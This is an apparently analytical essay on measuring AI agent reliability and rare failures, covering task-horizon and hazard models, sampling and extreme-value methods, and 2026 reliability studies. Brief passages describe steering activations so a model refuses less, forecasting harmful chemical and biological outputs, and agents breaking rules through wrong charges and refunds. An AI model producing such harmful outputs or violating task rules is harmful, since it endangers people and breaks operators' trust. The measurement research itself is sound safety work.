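Even with a shared slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is constant only if difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible rising curve and found that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the range were completely flat, an agent that succeeded on half of the 30-minute tasks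 would also succeed on only half of the 2-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be under 2 minutes. As the agent improved, its 50% horizon would move well beyond 30 minutes while its 80% horizon stayed below 2, and later the 80% horizon would jump. The ratio would rise and then fall without any change in how evenly the agent was improving.

The new curve predicted unseen results better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two fits are nearly identical.

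### What repeated runs add to the hazard debate

Ord and Hamilton inferred how the hazard changes within a task from success rates on different tasks. Zhao shows that this inference doesn't work. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard with a half-life of one hour, and the other half have a constant hazard with a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate on one-hour tasks is 73%, so the first hour costs 27% of runs. Between 7 and 8 hours, the average success rate falls by only about 5% of its value, because the agent has little left to lose on the harder kind of task. The pooled curve looks like a falling hazard, although the hazard is constant within each task. (Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.)

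Zhao gives an exact condition for when METR's logistic curve shows how the hazard changes within tasks. If β is above 1, the hazard must rise. Otherwise, a rising, constant or falling hazard could each have produced the curve. β is above 1 when the 50% horizon is less than four times the 80% horizon. The ratios for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are well above four, so their curves are compatible with all three.

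Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling, provided that runs are independent given the task and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Under a constant hazard, succeeding on both of two runs of a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding on one run of a two-hour task, so the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of length. The shift is smaller if the hazard rises and larger if it falls.

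In METR's data, runs of the same task agree with each other more than the constant-hazard model predicts. Zhao estimated the shift for each model, and no 95% interval in the main analyses lay entirely above one doubling, as a falling hazard would require. For all five leading models in METR's original data, the interval lay entirely below one doubling, which suggests a rising hazard. The newer data are less clear. Three of five leading models had intervals below one doubling when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, but none of ten did when he kept only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

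This is evidence against reading Hamilton's fits as proof that the hazard falls as a task goes on, and weaker evidence that it rises. Zhao's tests would probably miss moderate dependence between runs. His model also assumes that a long task is a short one that continues, and METR's data cannot be used to check this because no task appears at two lengths. If the assumption is wrong, the same numbers may only mean that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a person needs. His paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and code, though he reports checking the results himself.

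Whether splitting a task improves an agent's chance of completing it depends on whether the hazard rises or falls as the agent works. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, and a developer gives each half to a fresh run, with a perfect handover. If the hazard is constant, the chance stays at 50%. If the hazard rises in proportion to progress (κ = 2 within the task), the chance increases to 71%. If the hazard falls with κ = 0.5, the chance drops to 38%. METR deliberately chose tasks that are hard to split into independent pieces, so testing this would require different tasks, run at several lengths.

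### Using people as the yardstick

A fixed success rate can be a strange standard for long tasks, because people also fail at them. One proposal is to find the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as a person, which is where their fitted curves of success rate against task length cross. On METR's original data, the 50% horizon was 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 98 minutes for the human testers. But the human success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so the curves crossed at about four and a half hours, and people were more reliable than GPT-5 on tasks longer than that.

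The crossing point becomes very unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. With log-odds a − b log₂ t for each curve, where t is in minutes, the curves cross at

log₂ t = (a_agent − a_human) / (b_agent − b_human).

For Opus 4.5, the slopes of the two curves were 0.40 and 0.38, and the curves crossed at a task length of 444 billion minutes. METR's human curve puts people's success rate on 16-hour tasks at 22%. If that rate were 50%, the curves would cross at 36 minutes.

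The human success rates are also a poor standard. METR's testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which is why METR leaves out failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. The fitted human curve gives a success rate of 93% on one-minute tasks, against 98% for GPT-5. It's hard to believe that skilled engineers fail one in 14 of those tasks when it matters. METR could get a better curve by paying testers for success and recording why they failed.

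With better human data, comparing an agent's success rate with people's would be a good way to decide whether the agent can replace a person on a given kind of work. The comparison would still not show that the agent is reliable enough to leave unattended, because an agent that matched METR's testers on 16-hour tasks would fail almost four times out of five.

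## Estimating failure rates in rare hard conditions

An agent that works unattended will eventually meet conditions that were rare in testing. Suppose one hard condition accounts for 1% of an agent's runs, and the agent fails 30% of those runs. A new version cuts the failure rate in all other conditions from 5% to 1% but still fails 30% of the time in the hard one.

| | Old version | New version |
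|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the hard condition | 30% | 30% |
| Failure rate elsewhere | 5% | 1% |
| Overall failure rate | 5.25% | 1.29% |
| Hard condition's share of all failures | 6% | 23% |

The overall failure rate falls by three-quarters. A tenth percentile weighted by use would also improve, because the hard condition is only 1% of the distribution. But further improvements elsewhere can't bring the overall rate below 0.3%, so the developer eventually has to measure the hard condition and work on it.

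### What a random test can show

Suppose testers draw 300 runs at random from ordinary use and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. In general, n independent runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

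This limit applies only to the overall failure rate. If a condition accounts for 1% of use and the system fails every time it occurs, about one in 20 tests of 300 runs would not include that condition.

Adding random runs improves the estimate slowly. A test of 1,000 runs contains about ten in the hard condition, and if three of those fail, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 7% to 65%. Suppose the developer then halves the rate from 30% to 15%, which lowers the overall rate from 1.29% to 1.14%. Testers who compare overall rates need about 84,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% significance level. They need about 12,000 random runs of each version if they label the hard runs and compare only those, or about 120 if they test only in the hard condition.

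### Sampling the hard condition on purpose

In stratified sampling, testers divide use into strata (groups defined in advance) and choose how many runs each stratum gets. They then weight each stratum's failure rate by its share of real use:

overall failure rate = Σ w p, with standard error √(Σ w² p(1 − p)/n),

where w is a stratum's share of use, p its failure rate and n its number of runs.

With 200 runs in the hard condition, the standard error of its failure rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 24% to 36%. If the testers do another 800 runs in other conditions, the new version's overall failure rate has a standard error of 0.35 points, compared with 0.36 for a random test of 1,000 runs. The random test would average only a twentieth as many runs in the hard condition.

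The overall estimate depends on accurate weights. Without any weights, the testers would count about 68 failures in 1,000 runs and report 6.8% instead of 1.29%. If the hard condition is actually 3% of use, the true overall rate is 1.87%, and extra runs won't correct the error. Usage logs can understate the hard condition's share because people may stop using an agent where it keeps failing. The 30% failure rate in the hard condition doesn't depend on the weights, so testers should report it separately. Stratified sampling also can't help with a hard condition that nobody has defined.

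### Importance sampling

Sometimes testers know roughly what causes failures but can't list the conditions. They can then use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, where failures are more common. If an input x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) under the proposal, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the identity behind this:

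P(failure) = E_q[ p(x)/q(x) × 1(x fails) ],

where E_q is the average over inputs from the proposal and 1(x fails) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 runs, and we sample inputs from a proposal distribution that makes every failing input 10,000 times as common. About 100 of 1,000 runs then fail. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is correct to within about 10%. Plain sampling would need about 11 million runs for the same accuracy.

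A poor proposal can make the estimate badly wrong without any warning. Suppose the failures have two equally common triggers, and the proposal produces the first in 10% of runs but the second only once in a billion. A test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss the second trigger, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, with a small standard error. If the second trigger did turn up, that single run would raise the estimated failure rate by 500 percentage points. The method is still correct on average because these rare, impossibly large overestimates balance the common underestimates.

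*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates proposal distributions for harmful answers by steering a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an output, so that the model refuses less often. With 1,000 samples per query, the estimates generally agreed with brute-force estimates. In tests on flattery and false statements, the method's advantage over plain sampling was larger for rarer outputs.

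In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) compared this method and another proposal-based one with their own. They estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a story above a toxicity threshold. For one prompt, the true rate was about 4.4 in 100,000, and both proposal-based estimates were within 8% of it. When they lowered the threshold, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the same samples, both estimates were about 60% too low because the proposals had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. A developer that widens its definition of harm after testing and reuses its old samples would have the same problem.

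The paper's own method, Weighted Ensemble, samples every word from the original model. It pauses generation at intervals and groups the unfinished stories by how likely they seem to become toxic. It then copies stories in the groups that seem more likely to turn toxic and drops some of the others. Each group's total probability stays the same, so the estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

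The gain over plain sampling was modest. Each method was run 40 times with 14,336 samples on a prompt with a true rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. The table compares the spread of the estimates with the spread the standard formula gives for plain sampling.

| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate (per 100,000) |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 2.9 |
| Two proposal-based methods | 3.7 and 4.3 |
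| Weighted Ensemble, best version | 2.0 |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouped by toxicity score alone | 4.8 |

Even the best version had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself, and it reduced the number of samples needed by only about half. Plain sampling would return zero 84% of the time. The proposal-based methods seldom did, but occasional large overestimates made them less precise than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues were comparing their own method with rivals, so an independent test would be useful. The figure used as the true rate is also imprecise, because it is based on about 13 toxic stories in a million.

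### Outputs too rare to find

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, built a benchmark for estimating probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling. It used three small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python fragments or Spanish words. The task was to estimate how often a given token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction for what comes next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true answers and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then run the model only 65,536 times.

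Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that produce the token. The other two extrapolate from the model's activations. The better extrapolation method splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

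Importance sampling was more accurate, but Wu and Hilton still saw a case for extrapolation because, unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need to find an input that triggers the output. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random.

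Many estimates in their comparison were exactly zero, which their error measure couldn't handle. They therefore adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark with an error measure that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling estimates often stayed at zero.

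Parulekar and Liu also tried a method that approaches a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million, for example, is the product of six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, and a few thousand samples can estimate each stage's probability. They ran the stages on the model's activations, using a fitted distribution to decide which activations are plausible.

The best method depended on the relative weight given to overestimates and underestimates. When the two counted about equally, the staged method did best on two of the three models and tied with the recombining method on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method did better than the staged one because its errors tend to be overestimates. A developer checking for a catastrophic failure would probably prefer that bias, as long as it isn't too large.

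The work above all concerns single tokens from models far smaller than any commercial one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends importance sampling to whole passages by repeatedly proposing an edit to a text and accepting or rejecting it.

### Extrapolating beyond the worst result

The methods above estimate how often an event occurs. When outcomes have degrees, such as money lost, severity of damage or minutes of delay, testers can also use the size of the bad results to estimate how bad rarer ones would be. The usual approach is called peaks over threshold. The tester picks a high threshold u and studies only the results above it. For a wide range of distributions, the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

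P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The parameter σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the results have an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme results are much more common.

Suppose 5% of an agent's runs finish more than u = 10 minutes late, and the extra lateness beyond u follows a generalized Pareto distribution with scale σ = 4 minutes and shape ξ. The lateness that only a smaller share s of runs exceeds is then u + (σ/ξ)[(0.05/s)^ξ − 1].

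| Shape ξ | Delay exceeded in 1 run in 100 (min) | Delay exceeded in 1 run in 10,000 (min) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 16 | 24 |
| 0 | 16 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 59 |
| 0.4 | 19 | 120 |

The four curves nearly agree at 1 in 100, where a tester with 5,000 runs has plenty of data, but differ by a factor of five at 1 in 10,000. The runs also give only a rough estimate of the shape parameter ξ. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k for k results above the threshold. With 5,000 runs, k is 250, and an estimate of 0.2 has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.35. Even with σ fixed at 4 minutes, that interval corresponds to a 1-in-10,000 delay of 39 to 99 minutes.

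A lower threshold would leave more data, but *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that the approximation may not hold there. The shape parameter ξ also affects expected shortfall. The average delay among runs over the threshold u is u + σ/(1 − ξ), which is 15 minutes at ξ = 0.2 and 50 minutes at ξ = 0.9. The average is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

Claims about tail shape need more data than one might expect. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of text from four open language models. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, random noise in one model's inputs appeared to raise the shape parameter ξ by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 results above the threshold for each model, or 31,400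 prompts if 5% of results exceed it.

Zhou also found that the scale of the score can make a tail appear heavy. The toxicity scores were probabilities, which can't have a heavy tail because they can't exceed 1, but fits to them gave ξ from 0.9 to 1.2. After conversion to log-odds, ξ was between −0.18 and 0.

These methods need a graded measure, such as delay, and cannot extrapolate from plain pass-or-fail results. They also cannot account for a kind of failure that is absent from the data. Suppose a broken login page delays one run in 100,000 by ten hours. A test of 5,000 runs has a 95% chance of containing no such run, and the fit with ξ = 0.2 would put the 1-in-100,000 delay at 100 minutes.

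### Trends in the far tail

Ordinary quantile regression can fit a line at any τ, but its usual standard errors assume that the estimate is roughly normally distributed. That assumption fails when τ times the sample size is small. With 500 conditions and τ = 0.01, the estimate depends on about five of the results. The fifth-lowest result has a 90% chance of lying between the 0.4th and 1.8th percentiles of the true distribution, so the upper limit is more than four times the lower. For the fiftieth-lowest, which estimates the tenth percentile, the limits are 7.8 and 12.2, and the upper is only about 1.6 times the lower. The ordinary bootstrap doesn't fix this because resampling the data never produces a result worse than the worst one observed.

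Victor Chernozhukov's *Extremal quantile regression* (2005) keeps the fitted line but replaces the normal approximation with one from extreme value theory. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji (2016) report in a later overview, *Extremal Quantile Regression*, that the extreme value approximation is more accurate in the tails. They also describe bias corrections and modified forms of the bootstrap. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) applies the approach to financial losses and to very low birthweights, where doctors want to know which factors would help the babies at greatest risk.

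For eight releases tested on 500 conditions each, about 40 of the 4,000 results would lie below the line at τ = 0.01, and about four at τ = 0.001. When so few results lie below the line, the method gives more reliable intervals than ordinary quantile regression, but they can be very wide. It also needs outcomes measured on a scale, not just as pass or fail. Neither method can show a trend while the share of conditions that always fail is greater than τ.

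### Forecasting the worst of many queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) derives a graded measure from pass/fail results by estimating the probability that each query produces a harmful output. It then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. If a query counts as a condition and a harmful output as a failure, the method forecasts the extreme lower tail of success rates.

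One way to estimate rare failure rates is to convert each query's probability of failure, p, to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), then fit a straight line to the tail of the score distribution and extend it. The method assumes that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores. If one query in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score that one of them is expected to exceed.

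| One query in | Score ψ | Probability of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's output probabilities. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with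 72% for the simpler method.

In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers 100 to 500 times per query and checked for a keyword that suggests useful instructions. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. This sampling takes a lot of compute, and it would take more for an agent whose runs last hours. With only five runs per condition, testers can't distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

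The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests.

The forecasts can fail badly even without such a change. In a follow-up, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly split 2,300 prompts into 250 for fitting and 2,050 for checking, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

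A line fitted to test results may misestimate the rate of rare failures, partly because the tail may not be straight and partly because the line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompts, but ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred.

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that a forecast from a small set of inputs matches the worst results in a larger set, allowing only changes that lower a risk score. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. This could make later tests more informative, but training still needs examples of the rare inputs, and a failure that never appears in training may stay unpredictable.

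### Testing for a trend in one hard condition

When testers can produce the hard condition at will, none of this extrapolation is necessary. They can run it on every release and fit a logistic model to those runs alone:

log-odds of failure = a + bt,

where t is the release date in years and b is the yearly trend. If the failure rate stays near p and each release gets n independent runs, the standard error of b is about

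1 / √(n p(1 − p) Σ(t − t̄)²),

where t̄ is the average release date. Suppose there are eight releases at six-month intervals, with 200 runs each and a failure rate around 30%. The standard error is then 0.048, and the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 0.093 a year. If the estimate is zero, the data are compatible with a change over the three and a half years from 30% to anywhere between 24% and 37%, taking the starting rate as known. With the ten hard runs per release that a random test of 1,000 provides, the range would be 9% to 65%.

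A flat trend in the hard condition indicates a lag only if failures are falling in other conditions. To compare the trends, testers can fit one model to both groups of runs, with a term for the difference between their slopes. If the failure rate in the other conditions falls from 5% to 1% over the same eight releases, its log-odds decline by 0.47 a year. With 800 runs per release in those conditions, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.30 to 0.65, so the lag is clear.

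The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed. If only 1% of runs in the hard condition failed, 200 runs per release would give about two failures, and the trend across releases would be as uncertain as with ten runs per release at a 30% failure rate.

These intervals also assume that the true rate follows a smooth trend. A real release might do better or worse in the hard condition because of an unrelated change in training. If such differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, about six percentage points at a 30% failure rate, the standard error more than doubles to 0.10. With eight releases, the interval is then plus or minus 0.25 a year, and an estimate of no change is compatible with a true change from 30% to anywhere between 15% and 51%. To narrow the interval, the testers need more releases. More runs of the same releases would barely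 help, because even unlimited runs would only reduce the standard error to 0.09.

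## Evidence from language models and agents

No published study of language models has fitted a trend to the lower tail of success rates across conditions. Several studies from 2026 measured related properties, such as how consistently agents behave, how newer models do on harder tasks, and how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Some report that agents have hardly become more reliable, while others find the largest gains on the hardest tasks. They disagree largely because they measured different things.

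### Fifteen agents over two years

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used the 26 airline tasks with verified answer keys from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Tool calls failed at random with a probability of 0.2. And the tools returned the same data in a different format, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

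From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | Metrics | How they calculated them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)² for each task's observed success rate p̂, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions, order of actions, resources | Similarity between runs of the same task |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed formats, paraphrases | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
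| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity in tasks with a violation |

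Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's scores, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

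Recent models, especially Claude models, state a confidence closer to their real success rate than earlier models do. Recent models also break fewer rules. On the tracker's leaderboard, the least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks, and the four most accurate did so in 1 to 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Tool faults and changed formats reduced accuracy only slightly for most agents, but paraphrases caused large drops for several models on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Discrimination scores on the leaderboard range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, so users get a fair idea of how often an agent fails but only a weak indication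 of which tasks it will fail.

### Testing the scores

Five runs are few for a measure of consistency. If an agent succeeds half the time on a task, its outcome consistency should be 0, but five runs can't split evenly and the expected score is 0.2. In general, if the average score from five runs is s, an unbiased estimate of the true value is

(5s − 1) / 4.

The correction leaves the ranking of agents unchanged and makes the differences between them a quarter larger. Princeton chose the uncorrected formula to describe the observed runs rather than estimate the underlying rate. That formula replaced an earlier one that mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

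Outcome consistency also depends on the success rate, a problem that more runs won't fix. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on every task scores 0, while agents that succeed 10% or 90% of the time both score 0.64. An agent could therefore improve from 10% to 90% on every task without raising its score. On the leaderboard, the agent with 17% accuracy scores 0.80, one with 50% scores 0.55, and the most accurate, with 80%, scores 0.85. A flat trend in this score is therefore weak evidence that agents haven't become more dependable.

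The predictability scores are biased the other way. If an agent always reports 90% confidence, then as its accuracy rises from 17% to 80%, its Brier score rises from 0.33 to 0.83 and its calibration from 0.27 to 0.90, although it has learned nothing about when it fails. For the corresponding agents on the leaderboard, the Brier score rises from 0.43 to 0.81 and calibration from 0.36 to 0.80. So some of the reported gain in calibration may just reflect accuracy rising closer to the high confidence that agents already reported. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, and an agent that always reported 90% confidence wouldn't be underconfident at that level of accuracy.

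The ratios are capped at 1.00, and eight of the 15 agents, including the least accurate, reach that cap for tool faults. The test may have been mild. In the published pseudocode, the software retries a failed call up to three times before returning an error to the agent, with recovery probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Only about a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore reach the agent, or about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice. Even in a harsher test, a ratio of accuracies is insensitive to increases in failures when accuracy is high. An agent whose accuracy drops from 98% to 93% scores 0.95, although its failure rate rises from 2% to 7%.

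The harm severity score can get worse when an agent improves, because it averages only over tasks with a violation. Suppose an agent breaks rules in 10 tasks out of 100, eight times mildly (a weight of 0.25) and twice severely (a weight of 1). Its score, one minus the average weight, is 0.6. If the developer eliminates only the eight mild violations, the score falls to 0. An expected shortfall over a fixed share of tasks, such as the worst 10%, would show an improvement.

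The tracker also describes an apparent weakness caused by the software around the agents. While checking that software for ways to cheat, the researchers found that a missing component made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Before the repair, those tasks would have been at the bottom of every model's distribution.

The Princeton study shows a trend across releases, but its consistency measure describes the spread across runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. None of its twelve metrics is a quantile over conditions. The researchers ran each agent five times on each task, so they could calculate how performance on the worst fifth of tasks has changed, though five runs per task would make the estimate noisy.

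### The objection that capability is enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows from accuracy only in the limit, where an agent always succeeds and is therefore perfectly consistent and justified in reporting total confidence. Agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and benchmark designers keep writing harder ones. When an agent sometimes fails, its accuracy doesn't show whether it always fails on the same identifiable tasks, which an operator could route to a person, or on different tasks each time.

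Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, so accuracy is mostly enough for a rough ranking. Some of that correlation is built in, since the Brier score rises with accuracy. But three agents with accuracies between 50% and 53% have reliability scores of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80, a spread of about two-fifths of the gap between the best and worst agents in the study.

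The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is harder to judge, because the two are on different scales. Overall reliability rises from 0.69 at the bottom of the leaderboard to 0.87 at the top. Robustness makes up a third of the score and was already 0.92 for the bottom agent, so it had little room to rise.

### Newer models on harder tasks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a different picture. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied what models can do with far more computation per task than benchmarks usually allow. It gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks. It also used earlier results from ten models on 71 security puzzles.

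They distinguished progress in reach from progress in reliability. They defined a model's reach as the share of tasks it solves in at least two of five runs, and its reliability as the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. For each benchmark, they estimated whether newer models did better and whether the gains were larger on harder tasks. The table shows which effects were statistically significant.

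| Benchmark | Reach | Larger gain in reach on | Reliability | Larger gain in reliability on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles | Up | Harder tasks | Up | Harder tasks |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Up | Harder tasks | Up | Harder tasks |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up | Harder tasks | Up | No clear difference |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up | No clear difference | Up | No clear difference |
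| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Up | No clear difference | Up | No clear difference |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Up | No clear difference | No clear change | Easier tasks |

The study by McFadyen and colleagues comes closest so far to a lower-tail comparison. It tracks success rates on individual tasks over three generations of models from each developer. On three benchmarks, reach improved most on the hard tasks. McFadyen and colleagues name Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench as the exceptions for reach. Only the reliability result on HealthBench resembles a lower-tail lag.

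This result should be discounted somewhat. Task difficulty was measured by the median success rate of the same models whose progress was being studied. A task that every model always solves counts as easy and can't show a gain, so any gains have to appear on harder tasks. This is the ceiling effect again, since both outcomes are in percentage points. The hardest tasks, which no model solved, showed no gain either. The FrontierMath set also had only twelve problems.

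The reliability figures also leave out the bottom of the distribution, because a task that a model solves once or never doesn't count towards its reliability. This makes the model look more reliable on marginal tasks than it is. If its true success rate on a task is 30%, there is a 47% chance that it succeeds at least twice in five runs. When it does, its observed success rate averages 48%.

### Solving a task once and solving it every time

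Suppose the true success rate on a hard task is 5% for an old model, 50% for a newer one, and 95% for a future model.

| True success rate | Chance of at least two successes in five runs | Chance of five successes in five runs | Expected outcome consistency from five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | almost 0 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 81% | 3% | 0.20 |
| 95% | almost 100% | 77% | 0.85 |

A model whose success rate on a task rises from 5% to 50% succeeds far more often, but its outcomes become far less consistent. An operator who needs the task done correctly every day still can't use it. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because newer models can improve most on hard tasks while outcome consistency stays flat. Many of the hard tasks may be in the middle of the table.

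The studies also counted success differently. The Princeton agents gave one final result per run. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the model also learned whether each answer was correct before trying again. The extra submissions raised the success rate by between 6 percentage points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. In runs without that feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or the last answer. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

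Scoring a model by whether any of its attempts is correct suits a programmer who can check each attempt with automated tests, but a patient asking a medical question has no such test and gets whichever answer comes first.

### Success by task length

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) compared short and long tasks directly in *Beyond pass@1*. They ran ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) three times on each of 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They also tested a second version of the agent software that added a notepad, bringing the total to 23,392 runs. The table shows success rates without the notepad, grouped by how long a person would need for the task.

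| Model | Up to 5 min (%) | 5–30 min (%) | 30–120 min (%) | Over 2 h (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 79.8 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 47.5 | 22.2 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| Mean of all ten | 76.3 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |

These figures are averages within groups of conditions, all measured at one time, so they show a gap but not whether it is closing. A buyer should look at the group that matters for their use, because model rankings can change between groups. GLM-4.5 Air had the best score of all ten models on the shortest tasks, 2 points above DeepSeek V3, but scored 13 points below DeepSeek V3 on the longest.

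Task length affected scores much less in some kinds of work than in others. With partial credit for finished subtasks, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Human time is a poor measure of difficulty in document processing because merging files can take a person an hour but an agent only a few tool calls. An evaluator who defines the hard stratum as "tasks over two hours" would therefore mix easy tasks with hard ones.

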